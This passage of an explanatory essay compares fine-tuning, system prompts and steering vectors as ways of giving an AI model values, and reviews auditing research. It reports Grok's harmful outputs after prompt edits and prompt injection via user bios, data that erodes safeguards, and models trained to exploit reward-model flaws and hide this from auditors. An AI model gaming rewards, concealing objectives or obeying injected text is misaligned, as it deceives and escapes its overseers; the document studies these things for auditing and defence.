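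The first college would need those files too. If its assistant started lecturing people about omelettes, the college would correct the examples and train again from the original weights, with no reason to open the adapter. In practice, people who fine-tune a model start from its weights but make their edits in the data. Hartman's proposal to Debian, which would have accepted a base model together with the data for any fine-tuning, fits this practice better than a rule that accepts weights alone.

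### How weights fare on the six tests

| Test | Fine-tuning | Locate-and-edit methods |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Often wide, if the examples are varied | Uneven; an edit can miss a rewording or shift unrelated judgements |
| Containment | Good on most measured abilities, with some loss in following instructions | Good for one edit, poor after many |
| Persistence | Can survive argument and long reasoning, but later training can undo it | Later edits can undo it |
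| Legibility | Very low; the examples say more than the weights | The request is readable, but the changed matrix is not |
| Correspondence | Exact for the running model, but the weights don't show what produced them | The same |
| Parity | High for anyone with open weights | High on paper, though the methods suit facts better than values |

Weights do better than every form considered so far on only one test, correspondence. If the college knows which file its server loaded, it knows exactly which model its students are using. But it can't tell from the file whether the developer followed its published specification, or which training examples led the assistant to leave the animals out.

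The college is closer to parity with the developer here than with pretraining data or reward models, because it can train the same weights with the same public methods for a few dollars or a few hundred. The developer still has an advantage if it has kept checkpoints from before post-training, because the college can only add its edit to a finished assistant.

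## System prompts

The system prompt is the only form that many API customers can edit. The college could also use one, writing a paragraph about animal suffering instead of changing the weights. System prompts are the only form that is written in plain language, instantly reversible and available to most customers.

### Why a model ranks the prompt above the user

When a student asks a question, the software around the model joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new question into one text, with markers showing where each part came from. The model reads all of it before replying. The system prompt doesn't change the weights, so if the college deletes its paragraph, the model goes back to giving the old advice in the next conversation.

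Models learn in training to give some parts of this text priority. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order for its models as system, developer, user, tool. The system level can include OpenAI's safety policies, the developer is the business building a product, and the tool level covers text that the model fetches, such as a web page. In OpenAI's example, a developer sets up a maths tutor that mustn't give away answers, and a student asks for just the solution to an equation. The model should help the student factor it instead. The order applies to conflicts with binding instructions, but many policies are only defaults. Under OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a user can override the default against abuse by asking for a roast.

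OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to teach models which messages take priority. In each task, a privileged message gives a simple instruction, such as to answer only "Yes" or "No", and a less privileged message is designed to make the model break it. A short script checks the reply, so the training doesn't rely on a fallible judge model. On internal tests of conflicts between developers and users, this training raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 0.83 to 0.95. It also lowered the model's win rate in chat comparisons against an older model from 71% to 66%.

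### What happened to Grok

The fullest public record of system prompt edits is for Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok replies to users in public on the social network X.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, according to the xAI statement in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. Grok then began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI soon reversed the change but didn't disclose who had made it or how. Grok quoted an instruction to accept the narrative as real and to mention it "even if the query is unrelated", but *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that a chatbot's account of its own prompt is not reliable. Grok had also questioned the Holocaust's death toll, and The Decoder's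 *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that xAI hadn't clarified whether the same edit caused this.

xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to stop employees changing them without review, and to have people watch for problems around the clock. TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* named xAI and Anthropic as two of the few major companies that made their prompts public.

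Over the weekend of 5 and 6 July, xAI added new lines to the published prompt. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), one instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. Fortune (2025) quoted another, which instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, a software update accidentally restored some instructions that xAI had retired. The next day Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day. The update had been live for 16 hours when xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

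After testing the prompt with different lines removed, xAI blamed three of the retired instructions, not the public line on GitHub that early news reports had blamed. One encouraged Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending politically correct people. Another asked it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and a third to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. In an explanation reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), xAI said these lines had led Grok to put engagement above its core values and reinforce hate speech already in the thread.

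None of the three lines mentions Hitler or Jews. Matching a post's tone would be harmless in a thread about gardening, so the effect depended on text that the prompt's writers hadn't seen. The college could cause a milder version of this problem if it asked its assistant to match students' attitudes in addition to considering the hens.

### What outsiders learned from the published prompts

xAI kept editing the prompt in the days that followed. On 11 July it instructed Grok not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media, and on 15 July it restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. Because the company had published the successive versions, the New York Times could apply each one to Grok through the API and ask the same 41 political questions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the results.

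When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the 16 May prompt declined to answer without neutral statistics. With the 6 July prompt, it associated the left with more violent incidents. According to the Times report quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), more than half the answers had moved to the right by 11 July, mostly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. xAI also sold businesses a version without these editorial instructions, whose answers were much more neutral.

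Outsiders could change Grok's system prompt, run the system and see which behaviour came from the prompt, which is the kind of comparison that access to source code is supposed to allow. The test couldn't recreate everything Grok had read on X, but it gave good evidence that the prompt caused much of the political slant. xAI also repeatedly edited the prompt to change Grok's politics, so there is a strong case that the prompt is the preferred form for making that change.

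### How often models follow the prompt in a conflict

In early 2025, models were poor at following the system prompt when the user contradicted it. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o, pairs of incompatible instructions, such as a system prompt asking for at least ten sentences and a user asking for fewer than five. The models followed such instructions 75% to 91% of the time when nothing contradicted them. When the instructions conflicted, the models followed only the system prompt's instruction 9.6% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the model.

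Newer models do much better, though the tests differ. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between system prompts and users. On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 98.3% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93.1%, and the open-weight Qwen 3 235B 60.4%. Models did best with restrictions on topics and opinions, averaging 93.8%. They did worse, averaging 68.7%, when a user asked them to leave out details that the system prompt required. That is closer to the college's situation, because a student may well ask for a housing plan that covers only costs.

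The wording also matters. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses telling the model to ignore attempts to override a rule, average compliance on a matched set of conflicts rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. The college might not want its rule that firm, since a student who has already considered the animals may have a good reason to ask only about costs.

For someone running an open-weight model, the choice of model may matter more than the wording of the system prompt. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such models on 41 pairs of conflicting instructions about format, language and style. Every model followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when they didn't conflict. When they did, the most compliant model followed the system prompt 96% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B followed it 10% of the time.

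The researchers also put both instructions in the user's message and counted how often the models followed the first one. Moving that instruction to the system prompt raised this rate by 45 percentage points in Gemma 4 31B but lowered it by 29 points in Llama 3.1 8B. A college running that Llama model might do better to have its software insert the paragraph into each student's message. But the instructions conflicted over matters such as bulleted lists, and the same models might treat a moral consideration differently.

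### Long conversations

Those three studies mainly tested single requests. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites 2024 work in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and 2026 research in which several kinds of model complied less as conversations grew longer. One proposed explanation is that the prompt makes up a shrinking share of the text the model attends to.

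*Persistent Personas* (2025) used prompts to give models personalities and measured their traits during long dialogues. The traits drifted from the assigned personality towards those of the same model without a persona. By the same logic, the college's assistant would gradually return to the advice it gave before its system prompt mentioned hens.

A model's default manner can also change without a special prompt. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models with no system prompt drifted from their usual assistant character in conversations about therapy and philosophy, but only slightly in coding and writing. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, did find drift in coding, using real work sessions that were often far longer. After part of one such session, 17 of 23 models sounded noticeably less like an assistant than after meaningless text of the same length. For example, they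 would name a favourite programming language instead of saying they had no preferences. The change often appeared early and persisted, rather than building up steadily.

Inserting one short exchange that reminded the model of its role restored its usual manner in nearly every model tested. Control experiments suggest that the interruption itself may have caused part of this effect. Ding and colleagues measured manner, not whether models obeyed a prompt, but the college could easily repeat the paragraph about animals every few turns and test whether that helps.

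### How far a prompt can move political positions

Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, wrote 12 political personas of 70 to 250 words, ranging from moderate to extreme. They gave these personas as system prompts to seven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4.3, and asked 70 multiple-choice questions. The persona explained about 88% of the variation in economic positions and 93% in social ones, while the identity of the model explained less than 3% of either. The persona figures are high partly because the personas were designed to differ widely. The low figure for model identity is more informative, because a model that resisted prompting would have raised it.

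The control was powerful but imprecise. In five of the seven models, the most radical left-wing persona shifted economic answers less than a milder version did. Answers also tended towards common combinations of views, even when a prompt specified left-wing economics with traditional social views. A prompt about hens might similarly bring in views on organic farming or meat-eating that the college never requested.

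In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results from system prompts. They assigned models the role of a left-wing or right-wing adviser and asked yes-or-no questions. Most small or older models barely changed their answers, and GPT-4.1 barely changed its own, even when the prompt listed positions on nine topics. GPT-5 mini and nano did change theirs. Putting four sample questions with politically slanted answers in the user's message had a larger effect, especially on economic questions in newer and larger models.

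The age of the models probably explains much of the disagreement, though Bućan's personas were also longer and written as beliefs ("You believe…") instead of as a job description. Both teams restricted the answers a model could give, which makes it look easier to influence than it might be when writing a farm plan. Still, the college should try adding a few sample answers to its prompt.

### Selecting a disposition or changing one

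Some researchers argue that a prompt only selects among dispositions that training has already put in the weights. Bućan and colleagues distinguish a model's starting position, which anyone who controls the prompt can move, from limits on the positions it can reach. They argue that no prompt can remove those limits, and that removing them takes fine-tuning, intervention in the activations or retraining. An assistant that had learned nothing about how fish suffer would have little knowledge to apply if a prompt told it to care about fish.

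The usual reply is that for a deployed system only the resulting behaviour matters. A plan with perches serves a student equally well whether the perches come from a prompt or from 5 million tokens of training. If a value is a stable tendency in what an assistant recommends, an assistant that always runs with its prompt can have a value that its weights alone don't produce.

The distinction is also less sharp than it sounds. The college could paste a fish-welfare code published last week into the prompt, and the assistant could then use reasons that weren't in its training data. Fine-tuning may often work by selection too. A few thousand examples can make a model show compassion more often, but they probably can't teach it what compassion is.

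The reply seems right about the service that students use, as long as the prompt is present and the model follows it, but it is wrong about the weights. If another college copies the weights without the prompt, it gets an assistant that ignores the hens. When Maiya and colleagues gave models a character by prompt alone, the models often lost it when told to stop role-playing. Similarly, Codex still had its goblin habit for anyone who deleted the prompt line that OpenAI used to suppress it. An API customer can reasonably rely on a prompt for the behaviour they want, but a developer who releases weights can't.

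### What a published prompt leaves out

In July 2025, retired instructions reached Grok through a separate code path, so reading the prompt on GitHub was not enough to explain what Grok did. An API customer has a similar problem, because the provider may add its own instructions that rank above the customer's.

The text a model retrieves can matter as much as its instructions. Later that July, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering political questions. SpaceDaily reported that it did this when asked about Israel and the Palestinians, and that it denied having instructions to do so. In an explanation Willison quoted, xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and so searched for what xAI or Musk thought. When asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Nobody could have foreseen the searches for Musk's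 views by looking for his name in the prompt. xAI responded by adding a line requiring answers to "stem from your independent analysis".

A similar weakness caused trouble in August 2026, when Grok posted false accusations against Musk and blamed a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). Days earlier, IBTimes UK had traced offensive posts to users who exploited the text of their profile bios. McCauley and colleagues' results show how this can happen in a model that follows its system prompt well. Grok 4.20, an earlier model, upheld the system prompt against users 92.7% of the time but resisted instructions hidden in retrieved content only 61.2% of the time.

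A published prompt may not show which model it is used with. In October 2026, Musk said that Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). Models respond to prompts very differently, so the same words could produce different behaviour in another model. Some services also build a profile from each user's past conversations and add it to the context, where it can shift the model's positions even though nobody wrote it as a statement of values. Publishing a prompt also doesn't prove that the company is using it.

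### How system prompts fare on the six tests

| Test | System prompt |
|---|---|
| Reach | Wide in many recent models, which can apply a general instruction to new cases; weak in some small or older ones |
| Containment | Uncertain, because views move in bundles and an instruction can interact with whatever the user writes |
| Persistence | The text survives any retraining, but its influence can fade in a long conversation and ends when someone removes it |
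| Legibility | High for what the writer wants, lower for what the model will do |
| Correspondence | Easy to check for whoever runs the whole system; outsiders see only part of the context |
| Parity | Equal for the wording, but the provider can add higher-ranking instructions and decides how models learn to treat prompts |

The text of a system prompt survives retraining. Training on next year's syllabus could erase a fine-tuned concern for animals, but a paragraph in the system prompt would remain because the college adds it to every conversation. The college would only have to check that the updated model still follows it.

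The college could also use the paragraph to try out a change before making it more lasting. Once the advice on hens, menus and rat traps looks right, the college could train the paragraph into the model's weights, as OpenAI did with its policies in deliberative alignment.

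## Steering vectors

The college can make the paragraph in its system prompt firmer or milder only by rewording it. If the college added a steering vector to the model's activations, it could raise or lower one number instead. This method requires access to the running network, so it suits someone with open weights better than an API customer.

### Building a vector

The college would collect a few hundred pairs of answers to questions about food and farming. In each pair, one answer would consider the animals and the other would ignore them, and the two would otherwise be as alike as possible. The college would run them all through the model, record the activations at one layer, usually near the middle, average each set and subtract:

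v = (average for answers that consider the animals) − (average for answers that ignore them).

Anything the two sets have in common, such as the layout of a housing plan, largely cancels out. (Weight arithmetic does the same kind of subtraction with the weights of two fine-tuned copies.) When a student asks a question, the software changes the activations h at that layer to

h′ = h + αv,

where α is the strength. If a layer had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), v would be (2, 0). With α = 0.5, activations of (0, 4) would become (1, 4). In Llama 3.1 8B, h and v each have 4,096 numbers.

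An editor can also train the vector. Much as in fine-tuning, an algorithm makes the steered model more likely to write the example answers, but it adjusts v and leaves the weights unchanged.

Sparse autoencoders provide ready-made steering vectors. Movva and colleagues used a small one to describe differences between answers. A larger one, trained on a model's activations, breaks them down into a few active features out of many thousands, each with its own direction. If a feature has a label such as "animal welfare", the college could add its direction to the model's activations. But another language model usually writes the label, which may be wrong, and there may be no feature for the value the college wants.

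### Why one strength doesn't suit every question

Suppose the model scores two housing plans, one that considers the hens and one that ignores them. The margin is the first plan's score minus the second's, and each unit of α adds 0.5 to it. The margin starts at −1 for a question about free-range standards and at −4 for a question about cutting costs. The table shows the margins and the chance of getting the first plan if these were the only two answers.

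| Question | α = 0 | α = 4 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-range standards | −1 (27%) | +1 (73%) | +4 (98%) |
| Cutting costs | −4 (2%) | −2 (12%) | +1 (73%) |

A strength of 4 flips the answer about standards but not the one about costs. A strength of 10 flips both, but pushes the answer about standards much further than needed. A large addition can move the activations outside their normal range, which degrades the text.

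Real vectors don't add the same amount to every margin. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect per unit of α on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, using chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. The effect varied widely from question to question. In several sets, the vector made the wanted answer less likely for almost half the questions. Some of the variation came from the format. Many vectors worked better for one answer letter than for the other, even though the wanted answer appeared under A as often as under B.

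When Tan and colleagues changed the system prompt or the user's instructions, vectors that had worked before mostly still worked, though less well on average. They carried over best between settings where the unsteered model already behaved similarly. That is discouraging for an editor, who usually wants a vector for situations where the model doesn't already behave as the editor wants. The two models they tested are now old, but the same traits tended to be hard to steer in both (rank correlation 0.77), so the problem wasn't limited to one model.

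In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis released in February 2026, Braun (2025) looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the geometry of the examples. Each pair of answers has its own difference in activations, and v is the average of these differences. Across 36 sets of questions and the same Llama model, steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the two kinds of answer lay further apart along v. If the college's pairs about hens and its pairs about fish produced differences at right angles, their average would lie at 45 degrees to both and fit neither well. Braun suggests that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The college could check its own pairs for these problems before steering anything.

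### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the main methods on 500 concepts, with 144 training examples for each. Two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, had to work a concept into their answers to unrelated instructions. A judge model gave each answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 gave 1.5, and a zero on any of them made the overall score zero.

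| Method | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| Best trained vector | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Most of the steering methods scored far below prompting, even though their strength was chosen separately for each concept. Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the vectors improved little. The concepts came from labels of autoencoder features, and many of these labels describe particular words or phrases. It is easier to prompt a model to mention a bridge than to give consistent weight to animal suffering, so the ranking may not be exactly the same for values.

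Better methods have since narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that autoencoder features could come close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark if labelled examples were used to choose and name the features. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained the strength together with the direction, which removes the search for a good α. They also found that adding the vector to only a few tokens of the prompt, and not while the model wrote its answer, worked better than steering throughout. In Qwen2.5 32B, the effect could persist with about 1,000 tokens of context, which is much shorter than a student's long conversation about a farm plan.

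Another approach searches for a new steering vector for each prompt. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that two vectors of the same length can change a model's choice of words by very different amounts. Adding the same number to every word's score, for example, changes nothing. Their method therefore looks for vectors that produce high-reward answers, while penalising each vector for how much it changes word probabilities rather than for its length. It reached the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task. But it has to generate and score many answers for each prompt, and it needs a reward to optimise. The college would have to write the rubric described in the section on reward models before it could use this method.

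### Damage to other abilities

By October 2026, some steering methods had scored higher than prompting on AxBench's measure. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined what those scores left out by testing 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models. Its 15 measures included knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. No activation steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting without causing more combined damage elsewhere.

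One of the strongest methods learns a direction for every layer and varies its strength from token to token. On the larger model, it raised expression of the concept by 1.30 points out of 2, while the other measures worsened by an average of 0.12 of their range. Increasing the strength generally increased both the gain and the deterioration. The average weights every measure equally, so a college that cared about fluent farm plans but not competition mathematics might rank the methods differently.

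The damage also grew when the language changed. Yang and colleagues built vectors from English examples and asked questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Most vectors still produced the concept. But with the difference-of-averages method on the smaller model, the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 points in English to 0.58 in the other languages, while prompting reduced fluency by less than 0.02 points in either case. If the college teaches in two languages, it should test the vectors in both.

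Steering can also damage how an answer argues. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered three models with 8 or 9 billion weights on 11 kinds of behaviour, such as seeking wealth or condoning physical force. A judge model, checked against a human annotator, scored 15 features of the text before and after steering. Of the 495 comparisons, 424 showed a statistically significant change. Ambiguity increased in 94% of the comparisons and contradiction in 91%. Steered answers became less formal in 46% and more formal in 30%, and they offered less evidence in 49% and more in 33%. Perplexity, a common automatic check on text quality, correlated only weakly or moderately with these features, so a steered answer could pass such a check and still contradict itself.

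Adarsh and colleagues then tried to repair the damage with more steering. If a vector had made answers shallower, they added a second vector built from answers with deep and shallow reasoning. This restored the affected feature in 78% of cases, and the model kept its steered preference in about 93%. The repair removed unwanted depth in 96% of cases but restored lost depth in only 63%. The researchers applied it only to answers they already knew steering had changed drastically, and raised its strength until the feature recovered. To do the same, a college would need to run a judge model alongside the assistant.

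### Reading a vector instead of adding it

A vector can also measure a model's activations without changing them. Multiplying each activation by the matching number in v and summing the results shows how far the activations lie in the direction of v. In AxBench, the difference-of-averages method was poor at steering but among the best at detecting whether a passage contained a concept. It scored 0.942, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

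In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which represent character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that their method can build a vector automatically from a written description of a trait. The model answers questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it, and the vector is the difference between its average activations in the two cases. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen's vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination predicted how narrow fine-tuning would shift a model's personality. Adding the vectors caused the shift, and subtracting them suppressed it.

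This makes it possible to screen training data before using it. The editor runs an example's answer through the original model and measures how much further it lies along the vector than the model's own answer would. *DataShield* (2026) describes a cheaper version, which skips generating the model's own answer and scores each example as

(average activation over the answer − activation at the end of the prompt) · v,

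where v is a direction for complying with requests. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples from ordinary-looking data made harmful requests succeed much more often. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones preserved the models' safeguards. The fast ranking method that Kowal and colleagues tested rests on the same idea.

The college could score next year's syllabus with its own vector to find the worked answers most likely to erode the assistant's concern for animals. It could then rewrite those answers, since Luo and colleagues found that rewriting was more reliable than deleting. These experiments covered safety and other general traits, so the college would have to confirm the ranking by retraining on a small sample.

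Researchers can make a similar measurement throughout training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes taking seven trait directions from the original model and keeping them fixed. At each checkpoint, the researchers run 115 neutral prompts and record how far the average activations have moved along each direction.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, argue that persona vectors are more useful as probes than as controls. They tried to steer Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight model, on 53 traits. They called a trait natural if the model already showed it strongly and steering added little, steerable if steering increased it from a lower level, and intractable if neither applied. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Steering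 had its largest effects on traits the models don't normally show, such as exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy. The college's assistant leaves animals out of its answers, so concern for them might be either steerable or intractable. Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen with two vectors at once, trying all 171 pairs of 19 traits. Some pairs of steerable traits cancelled each other out, so adding brevity and concern for hens together might not produce both.

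### Measuring drift from the assistant's character

The assistant axis measures something broader than a single trait. *The Assistant Axis* had three open-weight models play 275 roles and recorded the average activations for each role. The roles differed mainly along a line from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, with the ordinary assistant at the consultants' end. The axis is the assistant's average activations minus the average across all the roles. Base models already have a version of this axis, and steering along it brings out therapists and consultants, so later training seems to build on human characters from the pretraining text.

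A model's position on the axis depends mainly on the user's latest message. Messages that show distress or demand that the model reflect on its own nature move it away from the assistant. The further a model was from the assistant, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question on the next turn, with moderate correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But distance alone doesn't identify the persona the model has adopted. The "angel" and "demon" personas were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

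The researchers also used the axis to correct drift, but only when needed. They set a threshold τ and changed the activations to

h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0),

with v scaled to length 1. If τ is 5, activations at 3 move up to 5 and activations at 7 stay where they are. Applied to a band of layers, this cut harmful answers to jailbreaks based on role-play by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. A threshold avoids the excess push in the example of the two housing questions, because it gives each answer only what it lacks. For the college, however, the axis itself is the wrong measure, since an assistant can be perfectly in character and still ignore the hens.

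### Does a vector named "honesty" stand for honesty?

A vector gets its name from the examples that its makers chose. If their honest examples were also more formal, adding the vector may make answers more formal. Even careful examples leave a deeper ambiguity, which Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, set out mathematically. For small changes, the effect of v on the model's scores for the next word is roughly Jv, where J is a table showing how each activation affects each score. If Jv₀ = 0 for some other vector v₀, then

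J(v + v₀) = Jv,

and the two vectors v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Suppose the later layers respond only to the first two of three numbers. Then (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) steer identically, and no amount of observed behaviour can show which of them is "honesty".

Someone who only wants to steer may not care which vector they use, because either will work. The ambiguity is a more serious problem for monitoring, because the two vectors give different readings. For activations of (0, 0, 2), the first gives 0 and the second gives 10.

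Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested five traits, including truthfulness, in two models. For each trait in each model, they built one vector from the difference of averages and another from the direction in which the activations varied most. The two vectors in each pair pointed in largely different directions, and in three of the ten pairs they were partly opposed, yet the answers steered with each scored about the same. This is weaker evidence than the algebra, because the scores would also be similar if neither vector had changed the answers much.

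Other work suggests that such names are too broad. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorts the answers that show an "evil" persona by a psychologist's four roots of evil. Harm in the name of an ideal and attacks by someone whose pride has been hurt were rare. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares persona vectors with the features found by a relative of the sparse autoencoder. No single feature closely matched any of the vectors. The "evil" vector combined features for violence and manipulation with one for elaborate dramatic prose, so it may partly measure the style of a theatrical villain. The "hallucinating" vector also included the dramatic prose feature.

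A vector's label can also become inaccurate when the model changes persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a model encodes the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on the persona it has adopted. A vector built from the ordinary assistant persona may therefore measure the trait poorly after the model has drifted from that persona, which is when monitoring is most needed.

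The names can still be useful. If a vector detects lies in new settings, and removing it makes a model lie more, there is some reason to call it honesty. But its makers also have to show that it doesn't respond just as strongly to things that only resemble honesty. The college could test its own vector on a dog-grooming advert, which mentions animals but no suffering, and on a hospital report, which mentions suffering but no animals. If both scored as high as an account of an overcrowded broiler shed, "concern for animal suffering" would be the wrong label.

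### A vector fits one model

The numbers in a vector have meaning only in the network they came from. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 activations at each layer, so a vector from Llama 3.1 8B has the wrong length for it. Two models with layers of the same size can still use different directions for the same trait.

Closely related models are an exception. When Zeng and colleagues tried to build an "evil" vector for gpt-oss-20b, the model refused to write the evil examples, so they had no average to subtract from. A vector from a fine-tuned version worked in the original model, although the model's written reasoning still contained some refusals. Researchers have also transferred persona vectors between unrelated models by first training a crosscoder on the activations of both. The college shouldn't need a crosscoder, because it could keep its pairs of answers and build a new vector whenever it changed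 models.

The pairs are therefore closer to source code than the vector is. Nobody improves a steering vector by editing its 4,096 numbers directly. To stop the assistant from mentioning animals in bread recipes, the college would add pairs about baking and subtract the averages again. Someone who receives only the vector can change its strength or reverse it, but can't tell which examples produced it.

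### How steering vectors fare on the six tests

| Test | Steering vector |
|---|---|
| Reach | Uneven; the same vector can work on one question and backfire on another |
| Containment | Worse than prompting at similar strength, with changes in reasoning, fluency and tone |
| Persistence | Lasts while the software adds it, but needs checking after every retraining |
| Legibility | The examples are readable, the numbers are not, and the name may mislead |
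| Correspondence | Exact for whoever runs the system; customers can't see whether a provider is steering |
| Parity | High with open weights, none through an ordinary API |

A college can afford to search for steering vectors with the same procedure a developer would use. Zeng and colleagues put a full search over layers and strengths at around 10 GPU-hours per trait, or roughly $20 at the price estimated earlier. But the developer can do more with the result. If a vector shows that a batch of training data is making the assistant callous, the developer can remove the batch and retrain from an earlier checkpoint. A college with only the finished weights has to subtract the vector or fine-tune the model to counteract the callousness.

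## What an outside auditor can establish from each form

The college knows what it changed in its assistant, so it knows what to test. An outside auditor starts with a finished model and much less information. Someone auditing the assistant for an animal charity might want to know what it values, such as how much weight it gives to a hen's suffering, and whether the developer really made it from its published data and specification. These questions are largely separate. A developer can honestly publish everything it used and still get values that nobody foresaw, and an auditor can measure a model's values without knowing where they came from.

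### A game with a hidden objective

Auditors of a real model never learn what they missed, so researchers test how well auditing works by planting something in a model and asking other people to find it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue the objective of getting high scores from reward models. They first trained it on invented documents about supposed flaws in reward models, such as a tendency to rate recipes higher when they contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it went on to exploit others that it had only encountered in the documents. Its odd recipes were a symptom of the broader objective. Further training taught it not to admit what it was doing.

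Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using searches of the data, sparse autoencoders and prompts designed to make the model reveal it. The fourth team could only talk to the model through an API, and didn't find it. Only one team was in that position, so the game can't show whether it failed because it lacked access or for another reason.

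People can play such a game only once, because they then know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported giving the same model to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. An agent with chat, interpretability tools and a way to search the training data by meaning found the objective in 13% of runs, and it tended to fixate on an early idea. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. In one run, interpretability tools led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which it confirmed by questioning the model.

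Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning the game. It had used the same game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model. The search also had an unusual advantage because the planted documents described the flaws in plain words.

### Fourteen hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested auditing on a much wider range of models. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or faking solutions to impossible coding problems. In one behaviour, which resembles the college's edit, the model cares strongly about animal welfare and withholds information from users who might harm animals.

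The researchers made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. Two learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, and two from 40,000 documents that described it. In each pair, one model then learned not to confess by imitating evasive answers. The other had a tougher version of this training, which also penalised it for confessing.

An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each run it listed ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. This standard is generous, because an auditor who gives a regulator ten guesses hasn't yet established any of them.

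| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
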